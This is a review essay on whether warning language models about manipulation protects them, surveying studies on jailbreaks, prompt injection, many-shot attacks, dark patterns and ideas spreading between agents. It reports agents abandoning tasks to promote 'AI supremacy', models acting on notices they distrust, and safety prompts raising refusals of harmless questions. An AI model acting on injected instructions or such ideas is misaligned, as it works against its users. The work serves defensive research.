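# Does naming an attack protect language models against it? Evidence on warnings and their limits

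## What warning a model means and how protection is measured

The simplest way to protect an AI system from manipulation is to warn it, and developers often do. For example, a shopping agent is a program that browses online stores and places orders for someone. Before it opens a site, its developer can add a few lines of text explaining that shops sometimes put a countdown timer beside an offer and that the offer often continues after the timer runs out. The text can then tell the agent to choose a different product when it sees such a timer. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how web pages mislead these agents, contains a very similar warning. It names the trick ("Urgency"), describes two forms it takes, and tells the agent to pick any item that doesn't use it. Researchers have tested warnings like this against many kinds of manipulation, with conflicting results.

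Such an agent is built on a language model, software that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot only writes replies, while an agent has tools that let the model's output click a button, send an email or make a payment. The model first receives the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, then the user's request and whatever pages, messages or files it reads as it works. A warning is additional text, placed before or alongside an input, that tells the model someone may try to manipulate it. Unlike fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on chosen examples, a warning does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input.

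In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers a user, or an agent acting for one, into an unwanted choice. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that slips a service into the cart and hopes the customer will pay for it at checkout. A fake countdown timer is also a dark pattern, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested one on a product page, along with fifteen other designs. Fake timers are hard to warn against because they contain no stray instruction that a model could recognise as foreign, and honest shops also run sales that end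 at midnight.

### How much a warning names

A developer can tell the model a little or a lot about the trick. The five levels of detail below cover most of the range, using the timer as the example.

| Rung | One-line example |
|---|---|
| General caution | "Some websites try to manipulate visitors, so be careful." |
| Name | "This shop may use false urgency." |
| Definition | "False urgency is a deadline that hurries the buyer and that the seller does not keep." |
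| Examples with refutation | "A page may say the offer ends in five minutes. Reload it and the clock restarts, so the deadline means nothing." |
| Exact instruction | "If a product page shows a countdown, choose another product." |

The rungs rank warnings by how specific they are. Whether more specific warnings protect better is unsettled. Real warnings combine rungs. The one in *DECEPTICON* includes a name, a definition and an instruction, but no refuted example. A warning that contains weakened examples of the manipulation and explains why they mislead is called a prebunk.

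Unlike everything above them in the table, exact instructions can be followed without any judgment. An agent told to skip any offer with a timer can do so easily, but it will skip real discounts as readily as fake ones.

### Where "inoculation" comes from

Prebunks come from social psychology. In 1961 William McGuire proposed that people can acquire resistance to persuasion much as the body acquires resistance to a disease, through exposure to a weakened dose. His treatment had two parts. A forewarning tells people that someone is about to attack a belief they hold, and the sense of threat gives them a reason to defend it. A refutation in advance then shows them a weak version of the attacking argument and answers it. For a language model, a general caution corresponds to the forewarning alone, and a prebunk supplies both parts. The analogy is loose because McGuire meant the forewarning to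 motivate people, and it is far from obvious that a sentence in a system prompt does anything comparable inside a model.

AI researchers also use the word "inoculation" for a training method unrelated to warning a model about attacks. In inoculation prompting, they add requests for a bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model shows that behaviour less when nobody asks for it.

The evidence on inoculation in people is extensive and mostly favourable. Across 54 pooled tests, inoculation made people more resistant to later attacks than either no message or a message that only supported what they already believed. It worked about as well when the attack used arguments the inoculation had not refuted. A stronger sense of threat did not bring significantly more resistance, which fits poorly with the theory.

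Much of the newer work teaches people to recognise a technique instead of addressing particular claims. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) showed Americans 90-second videos, each about a single technique such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy, and then asked them to rate social media posts. Viewers beat a control group at recognising the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, depending on the video. (This measure is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.) The gains were smaller on questions closer to behaviour, at 0.10 to 0.32 for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones and 0.10 to 0.22 for deciding what to share. The team also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which improved recognition by about 5% among viewers tested within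 a day.

People can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at judging what is true. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. A video about emotional manipulation helped viewers spot emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at that only when the researchers paired the video with an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether content is accurate, and they improved because they believed the true headlines more. Spotting a technique on request also differs from noticing it unprompted while scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports little effect in that setting.

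Protection also fades in people. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, gave people a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately afterwards, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. Bad News, a browser game in which players practise spreading misinformation, had an initial effect of 0.78, but it was no longer statistically significant nine days later. People's memory of the treatment best predicted how long its effect lasted. A model that receives the same system prompt at the start of every session doesn't have to remember the warning between sessions, so fading seems the least likely of the weaknesses found in people to carry over to models.

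A warning can also help people without including a refuted example. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Participants who first read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively shifted their views about half as much as the others. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

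Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or only more suspicious, which matters to anyone hoping to use these methods on language models. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists fourteen experiments on that game that allow the two effects to be measured separately. Six found that players got better at telling true news from false, by less than 0.2 standard deviations in all but one. Another six found that players became more suspicious of news in general and no better at telling true from false. The paper's own experiment, with 150 Indian participants, found no significant change of either kind. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer result from 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos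 improved people's ability to tell true news from false and did not raise general distrust.

Both camps separate discernment from suspicion in the same way, so they disagree only about the data. Both also have a stake in the answer: Sander van der Linden, who published the first evaluation of Bad News, is an author of the favourable analysis, and two of the three critics had already published a sceptical one. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, says that any such intervention may make people somewhat more sceptical in general, but that part of this effect may come from the design of the studies. For Bad News, at least, it is still unclear whether playing the game improves discernment or just raises suspicion.

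### Counting successes

Researchers who attack language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate depends heavily on what they count as success. If an agent puts the timed product in its cart but asks its user to confirm, the attack has partly worked, and two teams could reasonably disagree on whether to count it. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack works on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. A rate measured on a fixed list of attacks holds only for that list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker can see the defence and revise the attack to get around it, and may succeed much more often.

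A fall in the rate can look large or small depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A fall from 80% to 50% is 30 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 37.5%. A fall from 4% to 1% is only three points, but a relative reduction of 75%. The halving that Orchinik and Rand found is a relative reduction of 48%. When they pooled the same experiments in points, the warning reduced the shift by about two points on a 100-point scale. Both measures are correct, but readers can learn very little from a relative reduction without its starting rate.

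A warning adds length as well as meaning, and extra text of any sort may change what a model does. To separate the two effects, researchers can compare the warning with an irrelevant message of the same length. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Beyond Belief* when they tested whether warnings stop models from acting on false notices. Roozenbeek and colleagues did the equivalent with people by showing their control group a video of about the same length on freezer burn.

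Another part of the study by Kanaan and colleagues shows why this precaution matters. They asked models to rate the credibility of machine-written narratives and of genuine information from public agencies. For Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, an unrelated message lowered the ratings of the machine-written items by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and an actual forewarning lowered them by 0.17. Comparing the forewarning only with no message would have made it seem effective, even though irrelevant text lowered the ratings by about as much.

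The two messages differed only in their effect on the genuine items. The unrelated text lowered the ratings of genuine items even more, by 0.30 points, whereas the forewarning left the model somewhat better at telling the two groups apart. A test without legitimate inputs cannot detect this difference. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a participant counted as avoiding the timer if they chose a product that did not display one. On that measure alone, an agent that avoided every timer, deceptive or not, would get full marks, and so would an agent that never bought anything. Better designs pair each deceptive input with a legitimate one that resembles it as closely as possible, and report what the model did with both.

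### Better judgement or more caution

When a test includes both manipulative and legitimate inputs, signal detection theory can separate two things a warning might have changed, discrimination and the response criterion. The theory assumes that each input has a score for how suspicious it looks to the model. The model rejects inputs that score above a cut-off and acts on the rest. Manipulative inputs score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width. Discrimination is how well the model tells manipulative inputs from legitimate ones, and d′ (read "d-prime") measures it as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion is the position of the cut-off, or how suspicious an input must look before the model rejects it.

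Suppose that a model acts on 80% of false requests and 95% of genuine ones, and that after a warning it acts on 50% and 79%. A z-score converts each percentage into a distance. If the model acts on 95% of genuine requests, the cut-off must lie 1.64 standard deviations above the centre of the genuine curve, because 95% of a bell curve falls below that point. By the same reasoning it lies 0.84 above the centre of the false curve. Subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the centres:

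d′ = z(share of genuine requests acted on) − z(share of false requests acted on)

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on false requests | 80% (z = 0.84) | 50% (z = 0.00) |
| Acts on genuine requests | 95% (z = 1.64) | 79% (z = 0.81) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves | 1.24 | 0.40 |

Harmful actions have fallen by 30 points, and the model is no better at recognising a false request than it was before. The curves are where they were. Only the cut-off has moved, by a little over 0.8 of a standard deviation, so that the model now turns away requests of both kinds that it used to accept. (Researchers usually report the cut-off as a number c with the sign reversed, so that a higher c means more caution.)

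Subtracting one rate from the other would have missed this. The model acted on genuine requests 15 points more often than on false ones before the warning and 29 points more often afterwards, which looks as if discernment nearly doubled. Higham, a critic of the Bad News game, has shown that comparing average ratings of true and false news has the same problem, because the gap between the averages can widen when the criteria move, even if discrimination is unchanged.

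The calculation assumes equal bell curves, and it fails if a model acts on all of the requests or none of them, because the z-score is then infinite. Where a model gives graded ratings, researchers can use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine item gets a more trusting rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A d′ of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of a little over 0.7. Before any warning, the three models that Kanaan and colleagues asked to separate machine-written narratives from genuine information scored between 0.67 and 0.76.

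A warning that shifts only the criterion may still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common false requests are. Suppose the model in the example handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 are false. The warning prevents 30 harmful actions and blocks 1,584 genuine requests, about 53 for every harmful action prevented. If the harmful action would have emptied a bank account, and the user can confirm a blocked request with one click, many developers would accept that. They would be less likely to accept a shopping agent that abandoned one in six of the legitimate orders it used to complete.

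## The case that naming an attack protects the model

A current language model can usually explain what a prompt injection is, but when it works as an agent, it may still follow an instruction that a stranger planted in an email. People who favour warnings argue that a model often fails in this way because it doesn't apply the idea of the attack when processing the input, and that a few words of warning can make it do so.

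There are two versions of this view, and they lead to different predictions. If a model has never learned the concept, a bare name will do nothing, but a definition should help a lot. If the model has the concept but fails to apply it, a name or even a vague reminder should provide most of the benefit, and a definition adds little. Either way, a developer can write a warning the day a new attack becomes known, while fine-tuning takes examples, computing time and access to the weights.

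Most of the supporting evidence comes from models that detect attacks, which is easier than resisting them. A detector reads a text and reports whether someone is trying to manipulate the reader, but a model that has to resist the attack encounters the text during another task and must continue that task.

### Early warnings against jailbreaks

The first widely known warning of this kind dates from 2023. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues put each user's message between two short passages telling ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful content. This self-reminder reduced the success rate of the jailbreaks they collected from 67.21% to 19.34%.

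The self-reminder is vaguer than a general caution because it doesn't name an attack or even mention that someone might be trying to manipulate the model. ChatGPT must already have learned enough to refuse most of these requests, which fits the idea that models fail to apply what they have learned. The results cover one chatbot and the jailbreaks of that year, and later researchers have tested the reminder on other attacks.

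In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority or emotion, into 13 strategies. They then had a fine-tuned model use the techniques to rewrite harmful requests. Within ten tries per request, the rewritten versions succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where success meant that a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the top score for harmfulness. Existing defences did poorly, so the team built three of their own. One was a system prompt telling the model not to let anyone persuade it into unethical behaviour. The other two used a summariser to reduce the request to its core before the model answered.

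All three helped, and they also worked against jailbreaks that did not rely on persuasion. Only the system prompt is a warning, though. A summariser protects the model by removing the persuasive wording before it reaches the model.

The most striking early result concerns many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant answers harmful questions. Models pick up patterns from examples in their input, so these exchanges make them more likely to comply. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested two defences that changed only the prompt. Without either defence, an attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests reduced this only to 54%, while placing a warning before and after the attack reduced it to 2%.

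The warning may have worked so much better than the examples of refusal because those examples had to outweigh 205 examples of the opposite behaviour, whereas the model could learn from the warning what all 205 were for. If so, this is one of the strongest cases yet for describing an attack to a model.

The same researchers also fine-tuned a model on the attack, and what happened shows why a single success rate can mislead. They tracked how unlikely the model found the harmful answer, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. This number fell as the attacker added examples, and it fell along a power law:

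−log(probability of the harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line. C sets the line's height at one example (the intercept), and the exponent α sets how steeply it drops. Fine-tuning raised C, so short attacks worked less often. But it left α roughly unchanged, so each doubling of the number of examples still cut the measure by about the same proportion.

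In an invented example with C = 8 and α = 0.5, the measure at 64 examples is 8 ÷ √64 = 1, and the harmful answer has a probability of about 37%. If fine-tuning doubles C to 16, the measure at 64 examples rises to 2 and the probability falls to about 14%. At 256 examples, however, the measure is back to 1 and the probability back to about 37%, so an attacker can cancel the improvement by writing a prompt four times as long.

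The 2% figure for the warning comes from attacks of a single length, so we cannot tell from it alone whether the warning flattened the line or only raised it. If the warning only raised the line, a long enough attack would still get past the warning.

### A definition for a model that lacked the term

None of this directly tests whether a model can lack the concept of an attack, but Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, came across a model that did. Their defence against prompt injection uses a second language model to screen whatever an agent's tools return before the agent sees it. If the screening model finds an injected instruction, it copies the instruction out. Ordinary software then deletes the matching passage, and the agent receives the rest.

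The team tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. It has 629 test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 throughout. An attack counted as successful if any of four standard injections achieved the attacker's goal.

When researchers asked GPT-3.5 what prompt injection was, it did not define the term correctly. They got a definition from GPT-4.1, added it to GPT-3.5's instructions and reran the test.

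| Screen | Missed attacks | False alarms | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% | 64.27% |
| GPT-3.5, no definition | 60.24% | 0.06% | 34.50% | 70.07% |
| GPT-3.5, with definition | 15.74% | 11.24% | 6.84% | 51.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.00% | 72.02% |

With the definition, GPT-3.5 missed about a quarter as many injections as without it, and attack success fell by four fifths. But it also flagged one in nine clean texts, up from almost none, and the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks than it did with no screen.

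The definition may have made GPT-3.5 much readier to call a text an injection without making it better at telling injections from clean texts. Without the definition, GPT-3.5 caught 39.76% of injections and flagged 0.06% of clean texts, which gives a d′ of about 3.0 under the signal detection model used for the earlier worked example. With it, GPT-3.5 caught 84.26% and flagged 11.24%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. The larger change was in the cut-off, which dropped by more than one and a half standard deviations. These values are rough, because a false-alarm rate as low as 0.06% rests on very few mistakes and the two curves may not have the same width, but they give no evidence of better discrimination. Being readier to flag injections could still be useful for an agent that can send money.

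Shi and colleagues report that the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did equally well under different prompting strategies, so they used the older model to study definitions. Naming an attack therefore seems to help when a model lacks the concept. By 2025, newer models no longer lacked the concept of prompt injection, which people had been discussing online for years. A definition should matter more for an attack invented after a model's training has ended.

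GPT-4.1's results also support the other version of the view. Attackers achieved more than half of their goals when the model worked as an agent with no screen, but when it served as the screen, it missed about one injection in 800. The model and the injections were the same in both roles, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the agent's failures. The roles differ in that the screen has one question to answer about the text, while the agent is carrying out a task such as paying a bill or booking a hotel.

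PromptArmor offers limited evidence about warnings because the agent never received one. The screen detected the attack and software removed it, so the agent had nothing to resist. The study's closest comparisons to a warning are two defences that altered the agent's own input. Marking where outside text begins and ends left attack success at 51.51%, and repeating the user's request brought it down to 29.89%. Neither is a warning, but both leave the injected text in the agent's input, and both did much worse than deleting it.

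Instructions to detect attacks are also useful only if the model is capable enough. Among the open-weight Qwen3 models, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.57% of clean texts. When the team let it reason before answering, it instead missed 75.71% of injections. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind, with or without reasoning. Shi and colleagues also ran an automated search for injections that could get past a GPT-4.1 screen. The five best templates it found succeeded 0.34% of the time with the screen and 36.99% without it.

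### Briefing models that judge text

Giving a newer model a full taxonomy of attacks might also help it detect them. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) tested this with jailbreaks in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They had 48 master's students in Rome attack an Italian language model over several turns, and sorted the students' techniques into seven families, such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They then gave GPT-5 the users' side of 91 conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it.

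With the taxonomy, GPT-5 flagged 13 conversations it had missed without it, and missed two it had flagged. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the taxonomy almost certainly had some effect. But all 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks. Without harmless conversations for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the taxonomy improved GPT-5's judgement or only lowered its threshold for flagging.

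In a second test in the same study, Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in each conversation. If the taxonomy worked by supplying concepts, it should have helped most on this task. GPT-5 found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific techniques one level down, the share rose from 14% to 20%. Since GPT-5 still missed most of the techniques when given the full list, the extra 11 detections probably came partly from it flagging conversations more readily in general.

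Two tests from 2026 are more informative because they include honest material. Both concern false claims in text, which are quite different from jailbreaks, but the question is still whether knowing how manipulators work helps a model recognise manipulation.

Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, took their design directly from McGuire. The model first receives descriptions of five common aims of disinformation, such as undermining trust in public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, and writes whether the text serves each aim and why. It then receives a second prompt containing the text, a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and its own analysis, and decides whether the text is disinformation. The warning corresponds to McGuire's forewarning and the analysis to his refutation.

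The team tested five models on English news articles and social media posts. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of disinformation a model detects with the share of flagged texts that are disinformation, and has a maximum of 1. The average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778. It rose more for articles than for short posts, possibly because an article gives the model more to analyse. It also rose from 0.789 to 0.849 on texts published after the models' training data ended, so the models were not just recalling old fact-checks. In six other languages, the average relative gain was about 20%, with the largest in Estonian, where F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.892.

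The models may have improved partly because they had to write something before answering. But one of the ordinary prompts in the comparison already told models to reason step by step, and adding the intent analysis raised its average from 0.688 to 0.771. The content of the analysis also seems to matter. On the team's own collection of articles, models were generally better at judging a text when they had identified its aims correctly, although there were exceptions.

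The scores don't show whether the warning itself helped, because it always came with the analysis, which is by far the larger addition. F1 is also an imperfect measure of how well a model distinguishes attacks from harmless cases. It penalises false accusations, but a model that starts out too trusting can raise its F1 just by accusing more often.

The best evidence that a briefing can improve discrimination comes from Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They first had a model label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that professional fact-checkers had examined. They then used the labels to write a briefing on 13 groups of strategies, covering how common each group is and which ones tend to appear together. For example, appeals to fear often come with conspiracy theories and invented facts.

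They gave the briefing to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to answer as one of 50 simulated American adults, rating how believable a claim was from 1 to 7. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. All the claims concerned events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. Some of the simulated readers also got a short reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't by itself make a claim false. The table gives the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

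| Briefing | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Prompt to think about accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 |

The AUC also rose, from 0.682 with no briefing to a little over 0.81 with the strategies, with or without the reminder. This suggests that the wider gap did not come only from a change in how the model uses the scale. If the curves have equal widths, d′ rose from about 0.7 to about 1.25. The full briefing also did more than make the model suspicious, which would have lowered ratings for true and false claims alike. It raised the ratings of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered those of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63.

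The gain was somewhat larger for false claims that GPT-4o-mini reported having no factual basis to judge (1.38 points) than for those where it reported some general knowledge of the topic (1.19 points). The missing-concept version predicts a difference in this direction, although here the model lacked knowledge of events and the briefing supplied knowledge of persuasion. Guo and colleagues suggest that cues about strategy stand in for missing facts.

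The reminder mattered a great deal for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims it had no factual basis for judging, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims was 0.88 with no briefing and 1.96 with the full one. With the strategies alone, the gap shrank to 0.44 because Gemini lowered its ratings of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower its ratings of false ones. Journalists and health agencies also appeal to authority and fear, so a reader who has only learned to spot such appeals will often find them in honest text. Pennycook and colleagues found something similar in people. A video about emotional manipulation helped them judge headlines only when it came with a prompt about accuracy.

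These effects may be smaller than they appear. Models that received the strategies also had to name the ones they found before rating a claim, so they did more work on each claim than the other models did. A model wrote every false claim and none of the true ones, so the briefing may have helped GPT-4o-mini notice machine-written prose. Guo and colleagues accept that their result applies only to AI-generated misinformation. The simulated readers also don't represent real ones well. When 749 American adults took a similar briefing, their gap widened by a statistically insignificant 0.23 points, although the briefing did help them with claims on unfamiliar topics.

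Guo and colleagues then gave the same knowledge of the strategies to the attacking model, which then wrote more believable falsehoods. Readers with no briefing rated these 2.94 on average, compared with 2.68 for falsehoods written without that knowledge. Briefing the readers more than offset this increase, lowering the rating of the most believable set of claims to 0.32 points below the original 2.68. The test contained 2,000 false claims and no true ones, so, as the researchers point out, it measures how far a briefing reduces belief but cannot show whether readers got better at telling true claims from false ones.

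### Warning the model that has to resist

In all of the 2025 and 2026 tests so far, someone asked a model to judge a text. A warned agent has to notice the problem without being asked, and then avoid following the text's instructions. The evidence on this is scarcer and more mixed, though some of it is very favourable.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, studied an intermediate case, in which a model answers questions using a document that is wrong. They took the questions each model could answer correctly on its own, asked them again with a paragraph arguing for a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. GPT-4o switched on roughly 28% to 56% of one set of general-knowledge questions, depending on where in the conversation the paragraph appeared.

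The warning, a sentence in the system prompt, told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document seemed to contain incorrect information. On that set of questions, GPT-4o's rate of switching fell by an average of 69.1%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 20.1%. The paper's main text gives both figures as percentage points, but they must be relative reductions, since a rate of 56% cannot fall by 69 points. GPT-4o's rate would then have fallen from about 44% on average to perhaps 14%, and GPT-4o mini's from about 75% to near 60%.

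The warning barely changed the behavior of four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. These were the weakest models in the test and the warning helped them least, which fits poorly with the idea that warnings help most where a model lacks something. The models did know the relevant facts, because Han and colleagues only counted questions that the model had already answered correctly. The researchers suspect that the open models follow system prompts less strictly. Another possibility is that the model must still judge whether the document appears to be wrong before the warning applies, and a small model may not notice errors in a confidently worded paragraph. GPT-3.5 had an easier task when given a definition, since it only had to look for injections.

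Every document in the experiment was misleading, so GPT-4o may have improved by trusting all documents less. That might make the improvement less welcome, because many people use language models to answer questions from documents.

The most favourable result for agents working together comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studied ideas that spread from one AI agent to another because each agent that adopts them passes them on. In one of its two settings, six agents share a programming project, and one of them starts with an idea to promote, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. That agent can only send messages. At the end, a model reads the notes each of the other agents saved for later sessions. An agent counts as infected only if its notes clearly advocate the idea.

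Without a warning, the harmless ideas spread among most of the models tested. Harmful ideas spread less, but the idea of AI supremacy still took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model. In some runs, the agents dropped their programming task to work for the new cause. A brief warning about self-propagating ideas in the system prompt gave agents what the team calls near-total immunity.

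This is full resistance, because the agents were busy with another job and nobody had asked them to classify messages. But the conditions suited a warning unusually well. A colleague who keeps writing about whales during a programming project is easy to tell from one who wants to discuss a bug, so a warned agent can reject the idea without losing anything useful. The ideas also tended to share a recognisable vocabulary of resonance, echoes and machine consciousness, whereas a fake countdown timer is much harder to recognise. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the threat as real but limited. They expect protections like this one to come under more pressure in larger systems of agents, because stronger strains of these ideas will have more opportunity to evolve.

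A developer can also protect agents with an example instead of a statement. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné and colleagues (2025) simulated a laboratory run by seven AI agents and introduced a malicious instruction that could spread from one agent to another. As a defence, they added false memories to the agents' histories, each showing the agent receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. They called this a vaccine, and it resembles McGuire's weakened dose more closely than most warnings do, because it gives the agent a record of having already handled an attack.

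In the passive version of the vaccine, the remembered agent refuses the instruction. In the active version, it also acts to stop the instruction from spreading. The defences made malicious instructions less likely to spread and succeed, but with some models, the safest agents also accepted fewer unusual but harmless instructions.

False memories of refusing are a form of example refusal, and example refusals had done almost nothing against many-shot jailbreaking. The memories may have worked better because the agents in the laboratory faced only a malicious instruction, whereas a many-shot attack includes 205 examples of its own. When instructions pass from agent to agent, the active version can also protect the agents that would receive them later, because the agent intervenes as well as refusing.

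## The case that warnings change judgement more than action

To resist a manipulation, a model has to recognise it and then decline to go along with it. Sceptics of warnings argue that current models often recognise manipulation well but go along with it anyway. If they are right, a warning that improves recognition would strengthen something models already do well, and much of the harm would continue. The clearest sign of this is the belief–action gap, in which a model carries out a request based on information it has itself rated untrustworthy.

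The sceptics expect a warning to change how a model judges an input more than how it acts on it. If a warning does reduce harmful actions, they expect it to do so mainly by making the model less likely to act on any input.

### A push towards refusal

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a study of models' internal workings, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024). It examined safety prompts, which are standing instructions to be helpful but refuse harmful requests. Developers put these prompts in the same place as warnings about manipulation and hope for a similar effect, though the two are different. The team considered two explanations of how safety prompts work. Models might be bad at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, in which case the prompt helps them do so. Or they might already recognise harmful questions but not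 refuse them, in which case the prompt makes refusal more likely.

To find out, the team had ChatGPT write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb. One question might ask how to construct a false story to deceive people, and its partner how to construct a sturdy bridge. The two groups were also similar in length, so a model could not tell them apart by verb or length. The team then gave the questions to eight open models of about seven billion parameters each, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts.

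As a model reads, it converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to predict what comes next. Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of each input, which should reflect both how the model has understood the question and how it is about to respond. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the hidden states differed most, and plotted each question as a point along those directions.

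Even without a safety prompt, harmful and harmless questions formed two groups on this map that a straight line could largely separate. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refuse, but did not noticeably improve the separation. This fits the second explanation. In signal detection terms, discrimination stayed about the same and the response criterion moved.

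The drawbacks of such a push towards refusal depend on how the model behaves without it. OpenChat-3.5 complied with 67% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt and 12% with the official Llama 2 safety prompt, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0% to 2%. Llama 2's chat model already refused every harmful question, so the same prompt could not improve that result, and it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

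These are small models from 2023, and a two-dimensional map leaves out most of what a hidden state contains. The harmful questions were also blatant, so a prompt could do little to improve recognition. Manipulation is often subtler, and the briefing that Guo and colleagues wrote did help models recognise false claims. A prompt can also push different questions in different directions. Zheng and colleagues trained a prompt made of numbers instead of words, which pushes harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Training that started from the Llama 2 safety prompt reduced compliance on a standard set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%.

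### Acting on notices the model distrusts

Kanaan and colleagues ran the most direct test of the gap between belief and action. They had two OpenAI models write 196 false notices, each asking the reader to do something. Seventy-nine request passwords or payments and resemble familiar scams. The other 117 are about logistics and give a false schedule, location or procedure. Each false notice has a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation.

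Each trial was a single conversation in which the model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked for the action the notice called for, and the model could use simulated tools to submit a form, make a payment, send a message or add a calendar event. The researchers counted a harmful action only if the model produced a complete tool call containing the harmful content. For genuine notices, they counted how often the model made the correct tool call. The table shows harmful actions when the model was given no warning.

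| Model | All false notices | Notices it rated 3 or lower | All false notices, no rating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Four of the five models were more likely to act on a notice they had rated higher, but for logistics notices that link disappeared in the four open-weight models, which acted on 93% to 99% of them. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, which it rated only 1.70 on average. Kanaan and colleagues suggest that recognising an action as risky restrains a model more than rating the notice untrustworthy does. Adding a wrong date to a calendar looks harmless, unlike sending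 someone a password.

When the researchers left out the rating step, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, including 27 points for passwords and payments and 7 points for logistics. Asking a model whether it believes a notice is therefore a mild defence, and a study that always asks first will underestimate how often models act on false information in ordinary use.

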